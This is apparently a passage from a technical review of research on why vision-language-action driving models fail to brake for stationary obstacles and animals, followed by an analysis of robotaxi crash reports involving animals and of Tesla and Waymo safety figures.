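A car travelling at 40 km/h, two seconds from impact, needs to brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop in time, which is about a third of firm braking. At half a second from impact, around a quarter of the collisions were unavoidable, but excluding those hardly changed the results.

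The models might also have ignored the objects because they looked artificial. To check this, the researchers took 308 unedited images with a real stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed and past positions supplied to the model. They tested ReCogDrive and the two world-action models, which use a single frame, so the false speed did not contradict earlier images. At 1.5 seconds from the vehicle, at most 1% of the paths were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough. At two seconds, between 23% and 29% were safe. The objects' artificial appearance is therefore not the main explanation, at least for these three models.

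Later training stages seem to have weakened the reactions. ReCogDrive and SimWAM both learn by imitating human drivers and then by reinforcement learning, with an ordinary driving score as the reward. Before these two stages, ReCogDrive's vision-language network learns about driving scenes. The next table compares the stages for objects two seconds ahead and speeds below 20 km/h.

| Model and stage | Ordinary driving score | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
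|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language stage | 84.1 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement | 90.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement | 91.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

Emergencies are so rare in the training scenes that a model can get worse at handling them while its average score improves. The evidence covers only two models, and ReCogDrive's largest drop coincides with a change in the part of the network that produces the path. But a company that chose between these versions by ordinary driving score would pick the ones that react least.

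### Two other studies that edit real scenes

Two studies from September 2026 reached similar results with different editing methods. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed pedestrians from recorded images instead of adding them. They compared the paths that six models planned with and without the pedestrian in 246 scenes from Singapore. The recording car was stationary in most of these scenes, so they also gave the models false speeds of 4 or 8 m/s.

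In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the pedestrian would be. Showing the pedestrian produced an avoidance response in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). A response counted as avoidance if the path moved by at least 0.5 m on average and gained at least 0.5 m of clearance. Even braking at 1 m/s² would meet the first condition, since it shifts a 2.5-second path by about 1 m on average. Some models also use earlier frames, which show a stationary car, so the false speeds may have disrupted their planning.

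Yang and colleagues also found that models can avoid collisions without reacting to pedestrians. DiffusionDrive planned to travel only about half as far as the human driver, so it seldom reached a pedestrian. A filter that made the images look like night changed every model's path more than removing the pedestrian did, and it raised DiffusionDrive's planned speed by 37%. The filter only roughly imitates darkness, but speeding up like this would be a serious fault on an unlit country road.

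*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model to add hazards to nuScenes scenes. The 3,181 edited scenes cover 21 kinds of task, with hazards such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian stepping out from behind something. Each of the seven models in the test planned a path through the hazard area in more than 78% of cases, and the worst did so in 92%. Some hazard areas are places the car must not enter, such as a junction where it should give way, so a path through one does not always mean a collision.

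A model can also change its path without making it safe. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most when the hazard appeared, by 2.2 m on average, but the path still entered the hazard area in 79% of cases.

### Written reasoning that calls for a stop

The Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan a path, which gives some indication of whether they recognised the hazard. When a pedestrian was added to the PhysicalAI-AV scenes, the explanation usually changed to mention the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but most of the paths still did not slow enough. The two models described the standing pedestrian as being in the lane at similar rates (60% and 56%), but Alpamayo 1.5 braked harder. By the end of its path it was 13.0 km/h slower than without the pedestrian, compared with 7.7 km/h for Alpamayo 2.

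Part of the problem with stationary cars was that the models often did not recognise them as stationary. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 more often wrote that it should keep its distance, as if the car were moving. The models may have learned that vehicles ahead usually move.

Theodoridis and colleagues then replaced the explanation with an instruction to stop immediately. The share of Alpamayo 1.5's paths without a collision rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of its paths still ended in a collision. For Alpamayo 2, no replacement text changed the result by more than 2.6 points. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak link between written reasoning and path in four driving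 models. Changing the meaning of the reasoning altered the path much less than blanking the cameras did. An explanation that mentions a deer is therefore poor evidence that the car will brake for it.

### Separating detection, ability and influence

A model may fail to brake because its internal features do not represent the obstacle, because it cannot produce a path that stops, or because the obstacle affects the path too little. In October 2026, Cercola, Luo and colleagues tested these explanations separately on Alpamayo 1.5 in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*.

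Researchers used simulator scenes from *Fail2Drive* to make pairs that were identical except that one scene contained a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead. The model planned six paths for each scene. At the first six sites, 58.1% of the paths entered the space occupied by the obstacle, compared with 65.0% at six new sites.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's visual features to distinguish the scene with an obstacle from the one without in each pair. Its AUC was 0.998, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle higher than one without in 99.8% of comparisons. Yet the model planned paths into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 m away. The classifier result shows that the features contained information about the obstacle, but not that the model used it to plan.

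The researchers measured each input's influence by changing one input at a time on 120 real clips. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras, and swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect. Some reliance on recent motion is appropriate, because any planner needs to know the car's speed. A test with a simulated vehicle stopped 8 m ahead was more telling. When the researchers turned the vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the average planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

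In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and almost none (0.01) with the distance to the object. This is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the objects were parked at the kerb and required no braking, and only 2.5% of the paths entered an object's space. A good driver's path would not depend much on the distance to those objects either.

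Training on ordinary driving can explain why a model would rely on its recent speed. Most cars keep roughly the same speed over the next few seconds, so a model that does the same is usually close to the recorded path. Examples that would correct this reliance are rare, because human drivers normally slow down well before they reach a stationary obstacle. Relying on recent speed is another case of shortcut learning, like PlanT 2.0's reliance on cones.

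The failure persisted when the model could replan as it approached. In 24 reconstructions of real scenes, the researchers put a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead, and front collisions rose from about one in four runs to four in five. Braking at 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop in time. In a second test, a vehicle already in the scene stopped. Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes that required braking.

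### Correcting the path as the model generates it

The remaining explanation is that the model cannot produce a safe stop. Alpamayo 1.5 generates a path by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in small steps until they form a plausible trajectory. Cercola and colleagues added a correction to each step without changing any of the model's weights:

next path = current path + model's own adjustment − η · ∇E

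E is a penalty that grows as the path extends beyond a safe stopping point. Its gradient, ∇E, is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it shortens the path. The factor η sets the strength of the correction. The safe stopping point depends on the obstacle's position:

safe distance = distance to obstacle's centre − half its length − length of car ahead of its reference point − buffer

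Suppose a cow is standing lengthways with its centre 20 m ahead of the car's reference point, and half its length is 1.2 m. If the car extends 4 m ahead of its reference point and the buffer is 1 m, the reference point should travel no more than 13.8 m.

With exact positions from the simulator, the share of paths that entered the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. At the first six sites, all the remaining failures happened at 8 m, where the car sometimes had too little room to stop. At the new sites, the share fell from 65.0% to 6.0%. In the closed-loop test with the halting vehicle, collisions fell from 13 of 24 to none. The car typically stopped 18 m short, which is safe but would be a nuisance in normal traffic.

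Cercola and colleagues conclude that the model could already brake and lacked only a strong enough connection between the obstacle and the path. Most of the uncorrected paths at 8 m support this conclusion, because they slowed nearly to a stop, although too late. The correction alone doesn't fully prove it, because a strong enough correction might shorten a path whatever the model had learned.

A car on the road has no simulator to supply exact positions, so the researchers trained a small additional network that uses Alpamayo 1.5's own features to estimate whether an obstacle is present and how far away it is. At the new sites, this reduced the share of unsafe paths from 65.0% to 11.7%, with no measured loss of progress on clear roads. A simpler version, which averaged the features over the whole image and so lost information about where things were, reduced the share only to 28.6%.

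The simpler estimator stopped working when the researchers moved from the simulator to reconstructions of real scenes. After retraining on the new images, it could detect vehicles but had trouble distinguishing stopped vehicles from moving ones. Lidar could in principle supply the distance instead, though the study did not test this.

### Retraining a model to brake

A company can also train the model to make the connection itself, for example through reinforcement learning, which needs no example of the correct path. ReCogDrive's version samples a group of paths for each scene and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every path in the group hits the obstacle and gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Theodoridis and colleagues tried this method on 300 edited scenes with 32 paths per group. Only 26.3% of the groups gave any learning signal, and only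 1.3% would have made a safe path more likely.

They therefore constructed the correct paths themselves and trained ReCogDrive to imitate them. They started from the version that had finished imitation learning but not reinforcement learning. For each scene with an obstacle, the software does the following:

1. It fits a smooth curve through the recorded path, so the car keeps the same route and only its speed changes.
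2. It marks a stopping point 1 m before the place where the car would touch the object.
3. It calculates the constant deceleration a = v₀²/(2·Δs), where v₀ is the current speed and Δs is the distance to the stopping point. If the result is above 8 m/s², it uses 8.
4. It places the car at distance s(t) = v₀·t − ½·a·t² along the curve at each moment until the car has stopped.

A car travelling at 30 km/h would reach a pedestrian 12.5 m ahead in 1.5 seconds. To stop within 11.5 m, 1 m short of the pedestrian, it would need to decelerate at 3.0 m/s².

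| Time | Recorded path | Target path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.2 m | 3.8 m |
| 1.0 s | 8.3 m | 6.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 12.5 m (reaches pedestrian) | 9.1 m |
| 2.0 s | 16.7 m | 10.6 m |
| 3.0 s | 25.0 m | 11.5 m (stopped) |

If the pedestrian is only half a second away, even braking at 8 m/s² is not enough to prevent a collision. The researchers kept such examples because they still teach the model to slow down as much as it can.

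A model trained only on these scenes might learn to brake whenever it sees an inserted object. The researchers therefore made decoy scenes, with the same objects about 4 m to the side of the car's route. The correct path in a decoy scene is the recorded one, without extra braking. Each pass through the training data used 11,742 scenes of each type (obstacle in the way, decoy and unedited).

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained ReCogDrive to handle pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. When they left out such decoys, in this case matching scenes with no pedestrian, the share of cases without a predicted collision rose from 75% to 94%. But progress on roads with no pedestrian fell from 67% to 22% of normal, because the model had learned to brake indiscriminately.

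Theodoridis and colleagues kept ReCogDrive's vision-language network frozen and trained only the part that produces the path. They trained it for three passes through the data, or 276 steps, and did not tune the settings. The results below are averages over all four times to collision.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, inserted people and cars | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
| Safety gain, standing animals | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
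| Safe paths, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Change in contact speed, standing animals | −0.2 km/h | −8.7 km/h |
| Ordinary driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The animals were a camel, a horse, a cow, a roe deer and a sheep. None of them appeared in the added training data, so the model had learned to brake for animals from examples of people and cars. The retraining had little adverse effect on ordinary driving. On the original scenes, the retrained model planned a path at least 20% shorter than before in 0.9% of cases.

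Roughly seven in ten paths in the animal encounters were probably still unsafe after the retraining, since almost none were safe before it and the gain was 28.1 points. Some of the collisions were unavoidable, because the average includes animals only half a second away. The study does not report results by species, so a good result for the cow could hide a poor one for the deer.

The animals were also computer-generated, using the same software as the training objects. The test with real stationary vehicles shows that the model had not learned to react only to computer-generated objects, but cars were in the added training data. Neither test shows how the model would respond to a real animal.

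The researchers infer that ReCogDrive's frozen network already encoded whether something blocked the road. This is plausible, since they gave the part they trained no examples of braking for an animal. But they did not retrain a network without general pretraining for comparison. In Mallak and colleagues' simulator tests, even the network without pretraining did about as well with animals as with cars, so pretraining may not explain the ReCogDrive result.

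### From a single plan to a moving car

Theodoridis and colleagues used only open-loop tests. A model that reacts half a second late in these tests may still stop in practice, and one that plans a good stop may not carry it out. Luo, Sheng and colleagues found that the gap between planning and driving can be severe. Their retraining raised the share of AutoVLA's cases without a predicted collision from 26% to 58%. But when the retrained model drove in closed loop, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of runs, compared with 36% before retraining. Two more rounds of training in closed loop reduced this to 12%. ReCogDrive improved in both kinds of test, so open-loop results are not always misleading, but they can't replace a closed-loop test.

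The same study also tested ReCogDrive on a real car, with a pedestrian dummy on a closed track. The original model passed safely in one of five runs, the retrained model in four, and the version with additional closed-loop training in two. Five runs each are too few to rank the versions, and the car was travelling at only about 10 to 16 km/h when the dummy appeared.

Theodoridis and colleagues ran their main tests at 5 to 40 km/h, well below the speeds on many country roads. In their test with real stationary vehicles, speeds went up to 99 km/h, but they used the highest only half a second before impact, when no car could have stopped. At 40 km/h, an object two seconds ahead is 22 m away, so the benchmark's obstacles were all fairly close and large in the image. A car at 100 km/h needs 62 m to stop, so the model would have to react to an animal almost three times as far away. An animal two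 seconds ahead would be only 56 m away, too close for the car to stop. The retrained model may have learned to brake only when an object looks large, which would be too late at this speed.

Computing time also matters more at high speed. In Cercola and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.3 seconds to plan six paths. A car at 100 km/h travels 64 m in that time, more than its stopping distance. The correction step added only 4 milliseconds, so the delay comes from the model. Faster hardware or fewer paths would shorten it. The models tested are all research models, and a production car may have a separate emergency braking system that none of the tests included.

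### Endless scenes and a limited set of responses

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude more broadly from their retraining that rare scenes are endless but require a much smaller set of behaviours, such as emergency braking. They cite *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for the US road safety agency. If Theodoridis and colleagues are right, a company could train the model on each response with a few kinds of object and rely on general pretraining to recognise the rest, instead of filming every animal.

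Engineers already label driving data in a similar way. The labels in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) combine a fixed list of driving decisions with an open-ended list of causes. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare situations, uses nine speed actions and seven steering actions. One of the speed actions is to remain stopped, which can't be combined with steering, so there are 8 · 7 + 1 = 57 combinations.

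The number of distinct responses grows when timing and strength are taken into account. *OnCue* (2026), which generates dangerous scenes with hidden road users, uses 288 core responses, including delayed swerves and braking followed by recovery. That is still far fewer than the number of possible scenes. It is less clear whether a model capable of these responses will select the right one.

An encounter goes well only if the model registers the hazard, chooses a suitable response and carries it out in time:

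chance of success = P(registers) · P(chooses well) · P(acts in time)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the values are 95%, 90% and 30%, so the model succeeds 26% of the time. If training raises the last value to 95%, success rises to 81%. But if the model registers an unfamiliar animal only 60% of the time, success is 51% however well it brakes. Training on responses therefore helps most where the model already registers the hazard, as Alpamayo 1.5 usually did with pedestrians.

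The animal test barely examined whether the model could choose between responses, because every animal stood still across the car's path and braking was always a good response. A ridden horse and a deer can need different responses, so the model needs some information about what they are and how they move.

A model that learns one response does not automatically learn another. Luo, Sheng and colleagues taught ReCogDrive to avoid pedestrians and then tested it at stop signs, where it stopped correctly before the line in only 0.3% of cases. Four rounds of training on stop signs raised this to 36%. The original model, without the pedestrian training, reached 67% after the same number of rounds, so learning to avoid pedestrians may even have slowed learning to stop at signs. In *Fail2Drive*, too, models mostly slowed for unfamiliar hazards but were much worse at steering round them.

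Some of the responses needed on country roads are also rare. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 rarely or never produced reasoning that called for pulling over, abandoning a manoeuvre or briefly crossing the lane line to get round something. Passing a horse usually requires crossing the line. Engineers can generate examples of rare responses, as *CriticalScenes* (2026) does for swerving and braking, but they first have to decide which responses to include.

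Decoy scenes also create a problem with animals, because they teach the model to carry on when a person or a car is 4 m to the side of its route. The model may do the same when a deer is standing on the verge, although the deer could suddenly run into the lane. Engineers could add scenes in which the correct path slows down for some animals beside the road, but they would first need a way to predict which ones are likely to run out.

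## The record with animals and new regions on real roads

Tests in simulators and on edited recordings can't show how often cars on public roads hit animals. Many of those cars have a supervising driver ready to take over, so a safe trip shows that the driver and the software coped together. Testing the software alone requires a driverless trip.

The main public crash record for these systems in the United States covers more kinds of crash for systems designed to drive by themselves than for systems a driver has to supervise. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a system being in use. For self-driving systems, they must report any crash that causes a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow or a set amount of property damage, or in which the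 car strikes a vulnerable road user. For supervised systems, a tow or property damage alone isn't enough. A supervised car that kills a dog and breaks its own bumper would therefore usually produce no report, so the record can't be used to tell which kind of system hits more animals.

### Fifteen crash reports involving animals

Platform Aeronaut, a site that tracks robotaxi fleets, republishes individual crash reports made to the regulator on separate pages, such as *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The table groups 15 of these reports, from December 2024 to June 2026, by what the company said happened. They are not a complete count.

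| Circumstances | Reports | Reports that mention slowing for the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Animal came out from behind or between vehicles | Dog, San Francisco, June 2026; cat, Austin, September 2025; pet, Austin, September 2025; pet, Phoenix, May 2025; pet, Tempe, January 2025 | 1 of 5 |
| Animal came in from the side of the road | Deer, Burlingame, May 2026; pet, Los Angeles, May 2026; raccoon, Del Valle, January 2026; dog, Austin, September 2025; cat, Paradise Valley, May 2025 | 4 of 5 |
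| Animal was lying in the lane | Duck, Austin, March 2026; dog, Phoenix, December 2024 | 0 of 2 |
| Animal was in the lane, with no further explanation | Dog, San Francisco, November 2025 | 0 of 1 |
| Another driver hit the car after it slowed or stopped | Dog, Phoenix, December 2025; bird, San Francisco, December 2025 | 1 of 2 |

Thirteen of the cars were Waymo's. The duck incident in Austin involved a car from Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer, and the dog incident there involved a Tesla robotaxi. At least three cars had an employee on board to supervise: the Avride car, the Tesla and the Waymo that hit the raccoon. At least seven of the Waymos had no driver.

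The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, and the regulator does not vouch for them. Companies can also ask the regulator to keep a description confidential. Tesla's description of its dog collision was still redacted when Electrek listed the crash, and Tesla released it only in an update filed in March 2026. None of the 15 reports gives the software's label for the animal or the distance at which the software first detected it, so readers have to infer the cause from the circumstances.

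### Animals that appear too late

In ten of the 15 cases, the animal entered the lane from behind a vehicle or from the roadside. Such a collision can happen even if the software recognises the animal immediately, because the car may have too little time to avoid it.

The deer collision is the case most relevant to country roads. At about one in the morning, a driverless Waymo was travelling at 48 mph (77 km/h) when a deer ran into its lane from the right. With the half-second delay and firm braking assumed for the stopping distances earlier, a car at that speed needs about 40 m to stop. It covers 30 m in the 1.4 seconds that a deer on the verge may take to reach the lane. The lack of time to stop could therefore fully explain the collision. But late detection may also have contributed. The report doesn't include how long the deer had been visible on the verge, and this is the only one of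 the five roadside cases with no mention of the car slowing.

A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows that a driverless car can hit even a familiar kind of road user when it has little warning. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), a child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo said its driverless car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Driving datasets contain huge numbers of pedestrians, so a lack of training examples is unlikely to have caused the collision.

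Waymo added that, in its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², hitting the child at 6 mph instead of 14 takes about 2 m more braking distance, which means braking roughly a quarter of a second earlier. Slower detection of an unfamiliar animal could delay braking by that much, and someone reading the crash report could not tell whether the system detected the animal late or the animal appeared too late.

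Braking for an animal also carries a risk. In three of the 15 cases, another driver ran into the back of the Waymo. In Phoenix, the Waymo had slowed and begun to change lanes for a dog before it was hit, and its passenger went to hospital with minor injuries. In Paradise Valley, the car braked for a cat, touched it and stopped. An SUV then hit the Waymo, and another car hit the SUV and a fourth vehicle. In the third case, the Waymo stopped at a junction after a bird flew into it, though it arguably didn't need to stop. A planner that brakes equally hard for every animal would cause more of these collisions.

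### A cat under a stopped car

In the best-known case, a driverless Waymo killed KitKat, a San Francisco shop cat, shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as the car was pulling away, but Mission Local (2025) reported that surveillance video shows the cat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car moved. Two witnesses said the cat had first sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds. A woman crouched by the tyre to coax it out, and the car drove off within seconds of her stepping back.

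If the witnesses are right, the cat was first in plain view and then hidden from the sensors. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that automated cars lack object permanence, the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. Tracking software can keep an object on its list after the sensors stop detecting it, so Cummings's statement that the cars have no memory at all is too strong as a general claim. But many trackers delete an object after a few seconds without a new detection, and this cat was hidden for much longer.

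To solve this problem, the software would need a rule to treat an animal last seen going under the car as still there until a sensor detects it leaving. Training on more pictures of cats would not solve it. The software could also treat a person reaching under the car as a reason to wait. A human driver could not have seen the tyre from the driver's seat either, but might have noticed the woman or heard her shout.

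The case is also a reason to read the 15 reports cautiously. Waymo first said that a sudden movement had left no time to react, and only footage from a shop's camera showed otherwise. Most of the other collisions have no public video.

### A duck and a dog lying in the road

Of these cases, Avride's collision with a duck comes closest to a car failing to treat an unfamiliar object as an obstacle. It happened in March 2026, at 8:07 on a clear morning, and became news in April. The duck was already lying in the road, and the car drove straight on at 15 mph (24 km/h), a speed at which it needed about 6 m to stop. The report mentions nothing that hid the duck.

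*Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a witness who said the car did not slow down or hesitate. The witness also said it ran a stop sign. The company, Avride, denied that, citing the car's data, but did not dispute that the car had hit the duck.

The car had several lidars, radars and cameras. With the pulse spacing used earlier for deer and foxes, a resting duck with a visible area of 0.06 m² would return about 44 lidar points at 15 m, well above the ten-point minimum. There are at least three ways the car could still have hit it:

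1. The camera network had few or no examples of ducks on roads and treated this one as background.
2. The lidar software removed the duck's points along with the road surface, because the bird was only about 15 cm high.
3. The system detected a small object but classed it as harmless, like a paper bag, and the planner chose to drive over it.

The first explanation is a failure of generalisation, and the third may be one if the software mistook the duck for litter. The second would apply to any low object, even a familiar one. Avride's statement, published in FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck*, does not establish which explanation is correct. The company said it was evaluating technical solutions, had temporarily excluded certain streets from testing and had given its safety staff more guidance. The employee in the driver's seat did not prevent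 the collision either.

In a similar case reported earlier, a Waymo travelling at 30 mph in Phoenix in December 2024 hit a dog that was lying motionless in its lane at night. The car needed about 18 m to stop. Dogs are common in image collections, so the species was hardly new, but the posture could have been unfamiliar because driving data probably contain few dogs lying flat on tarmac after dark.

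The collision with a dog in San Francisco on 30 November 2025 is harder to classify. The driverless Waymo was travelling at 20 mph at 8:17 pm when its front right side hit the dog. The report mentions neither a sudden entry by the dog nor any braking by the car. According to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, the dog was reportedly so badly injured that it had to be put down. The cause could have been darkness, the dog's late appearance or a missed detection.

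Unfamiliarity is therefore a plausible cause in two of the 15 cases and a possible cause in one other, but no report establishes it. Little warning is the simplest explanation for most of the remaining cases.

### Hard-to-see pets and Tesla's night service

Tesla has cited animals as a reason for limiting its service. On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that its robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 pm instead of 10 pm. He said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac, as Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

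This is a problem of visibility rather than unfamiliarity, since cats are among the most photographed animals in the world. At 18 m, the stopping distance from 30 mph, a kitten 25 cm long is about 14 pixels long in the image if the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. More training images could help a network use faint contrast, but not contrast that the camera didn't record.

Tesla's cars rely on cameras. Waymo's newest system has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars, according to Potter, and lidar supplies its own light. All seven night-time cases among the 15 reports involved Waymos, which carried lidar. But Waymo drives far more at night than Tesla does, and in five of the seven cases the animal came out from behind a vehicle or ran in from the side, so these cases don't show that lidar is useless in the dark.

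By Musk's account, Tesla keeps its cars off the road in conditions where it expects them not to detect animals, though the company may have other reasons for closing early. Avride also kept its cars off some streets after its collision.

### Animal strikes and distance driven

A fair comparison needs strikes per mile, but the regulator does not require companies to report distance. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

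The number of strikes is less certain. *Waymo hits a dog*, by the No Kill Advocacy Center, an American animal welfare group, counted at least 14 animal collisions by Waymos between mid-2021 and December 2025, with five deaths. The table above adds four from 2026, which makes at least 18, or about one per 15 million miles. The true rate could be several times higher, because some strikes may have fallen below the damage threshold for reporting that the regulator introduced in June 2025, and a car might not register contact with a very small animal. However, at least one of the 18 happened with a test driver, whose miles are not in Waymo's total.

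Tesla's robotaxis covered about 250,000 miles between late June and early November 2025, according to Electrek. If the September dog was their only animal strike in that time, the 95% confidence interval for the strike rate runs from about one per 45,000 miles to one per 10 million. That range is too wide for a useful comparison with Waymo.

Crash figures for human drivers are also a poor benchmark. The AAA Foundation's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) gives an estimate of 350,000 police-reported crashes in 2017, but this covers deer and other large animals, while most of the driverless cases involve pets. Waymo's miles come mainly from cities, so a low rate for Waymo would be weak evidence about forest roads.

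### Tesla's supervised system in Australia and New Zealand

Australia is a harder test of a new region because it has left-hand traffic, different signs and kangaroos, which had caused problems for Volvo's older software. Tesla released Full Self-Driving (Supervised) there and in New Zealand in September 2025. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* gives Tesla's figures for the first year. The collision counts in the table are calculated from the distances.

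| | System engaged | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 160 million km | 2.4 billion km |
| Distance per collision | 1.78 million km | 1.07 million km |
| Implied number of collisions | About 90 | About 2,240 |
| Distance per automatic emergency braking event | 17,432 km | 5,989 km |
| Distance per harsh braking event | 1,823 km | 180 km |

The collision rate was 40% lower with the system engaged. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since with about 90 collisions in the smaller group, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 26% to 51%. The more serious doubt is whether the kilometres driven with and without the system engaged are comparable.

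Tesla does not separate the results by road type. Suppose that cars have 0.3 collisions per million km on motorways and other fast roads and 1.2 on city streets, and that these rates are the same with and without the system. If owners use the system mainly on long trips, the averages could look like this:

| | Share of distance on fast roads | Collisions per million km | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
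| System engaged | 70% | 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 1.2 = 0.57 | 1.75 million km |
| Manual | 30% | 0.3 · 0.3 + 0.7 · 1.2 = 0.93 | 1.08 million km |

These averages nearly match Tesla's, although in this example the system makes no difference to safety on either kind of road. The shares are invented, and the system may well reduce collisions. But Tesla's figures don't show whether the system is safer or people use it on safer roads. Drivers may also switch it off in heavy rain or in car parks, where minor bumps are common.

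The cars in the two groups may also differ. 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD澳新上线一周年* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, says the system launched in the two countries only on cars with Tesla's newer computer, so the manual group may include many older cars with different owners. The software also changed from version 13 to version 14 during the year, so the average does not describe either version.

Driver takeovers are the most important omission for judging how the software would perform alone. If the car heads for a kangaroo and the driver brakes in time, the encounter adds distance to the system's record but no collision. Tesla does count a crash against the system if it was engaged at any moment in the five seconds before impact, according to 24tv.ua's *Tesla опубликовала отчет о полностью автономном вождении и поразила всех своими результатами*. A driver who takes over at the last second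 and still crashes therefore does not improve the system's figures.

The published figures don't list collisions with animals separately either. Harsh braking was 90% rarer with the system engaged. This probably reflects smoother driving, but harsh braking would also be rarer if the system failed to brake hard for animals. A count of animal encounters, with the share in which the driver had to intervene, would be far more informative.

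techAU considers the case settled and points out that Zurich Australia now offers cheaper premiums to drivers who use the system. That is some evidence from outside Tesla, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. But Zurich insures a car with a driver in it. In October 2026, Tesla cited the 40% reduction in a submission to the Australian Senate that also asked for a trial of autonomous vehicles in 2027. As Tesla Mag notes, the submission does not explain how Tesla counted the collisions. Even a perfect comparison of supervised driving would not show that the cars are ready to drive without supervision.

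### One hundred days in Queensland

*100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car* (Zheng, 2026) describes more than 100 days of daily driving in a Tesla Model Y with the system engaged. The research team, based in Queensland, recorded what Tesla's figures leave out: over 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the car showed an important limitation. The car never completed a trip without an intervention.

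Many of the problems concerned local rules and road layouts:

- The team had to intervene more than 90% of the time where speed limits applied only at certain hours, as in school zones. In one case the car obeyed a school limit in the evening.
- At a merge where vehicles from two lanes are supposed to take turns, neither the Tesla nor the other car slowed down.
- The car often struggled at complex roundabouts, and it weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge.
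- When the car ahead stopped near a railway crossing, Zheng braked hard because the Tesla might otherwise have ended up stopped on the tracks.

The system also mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians, which could lead it to predict their speed wrongly. Zheng does not mention animals among the recurring problems. The team may have encountered few animals, or the car may have handled them well, but the article doesn't give enough detail to tell.

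A new region can therefore be difficult even when the car recognises everything in view. A school-zone sign is easy to see, but its meaning depends on the time of day and the local school calendar. Not all the failures come from unfamiliarity, since steep streets crowded with parked cars exist in America too. Without a matching American test, the study can't show how much of the trouble was specific to Queensland.

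Zheng's results and Tesla's can both be accurate. If Zheng's team drove 50 km a day and recorded five events a day, or one every 10 km, the same rate over Tesla's 160 million km would give 16 million events, compared with about 90 collisions. Most of the events would probably have ended harmlessly without a driver. But if one in 10,000 had become a collision, there would have been 1,600 more collisions, and the distance per collision would have fallen from 1.78 million km to about 95,000 km. That is 11 times as many collisions per kilometre as in manual driving. Zheng does not give the distance driven, and researchers looking for faults may intervene sooner than ordinary owners, so the calculation shows only how strongly the result depends on the driver.

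Zheng also found the system more capable than many people assume, and precise enough that human drivers would struggle to match it. A car can drive smoothly for most of every trip and still need help once each time.

### One Waymo system in several cities

Waymo's expansion is better evidence about unsupervised driving. By mid-2026 it operated in 11 large American metropolitan areas and was testing in other cities, including London and Tokyo, according to Trucknews' *The sophistication of autonomous driving in the Permian Basin*.

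The crash reports list version 10 of the same fifth-generation system for cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles and for the car that hit the raccoon in Texas. Waymo therefore seems to use common software across regions rather than a separate system for each city. Maps and local settings may still differ, and the shared version may have been trained on data from all of these places.

The raccoon report also shows Waymo driving on a Texas highway with a test driver in January 2026, when its driverless cars were already carrying passengers elsewhere. Testing this way can let a company collect local examples and count interventions before it removes the driver.

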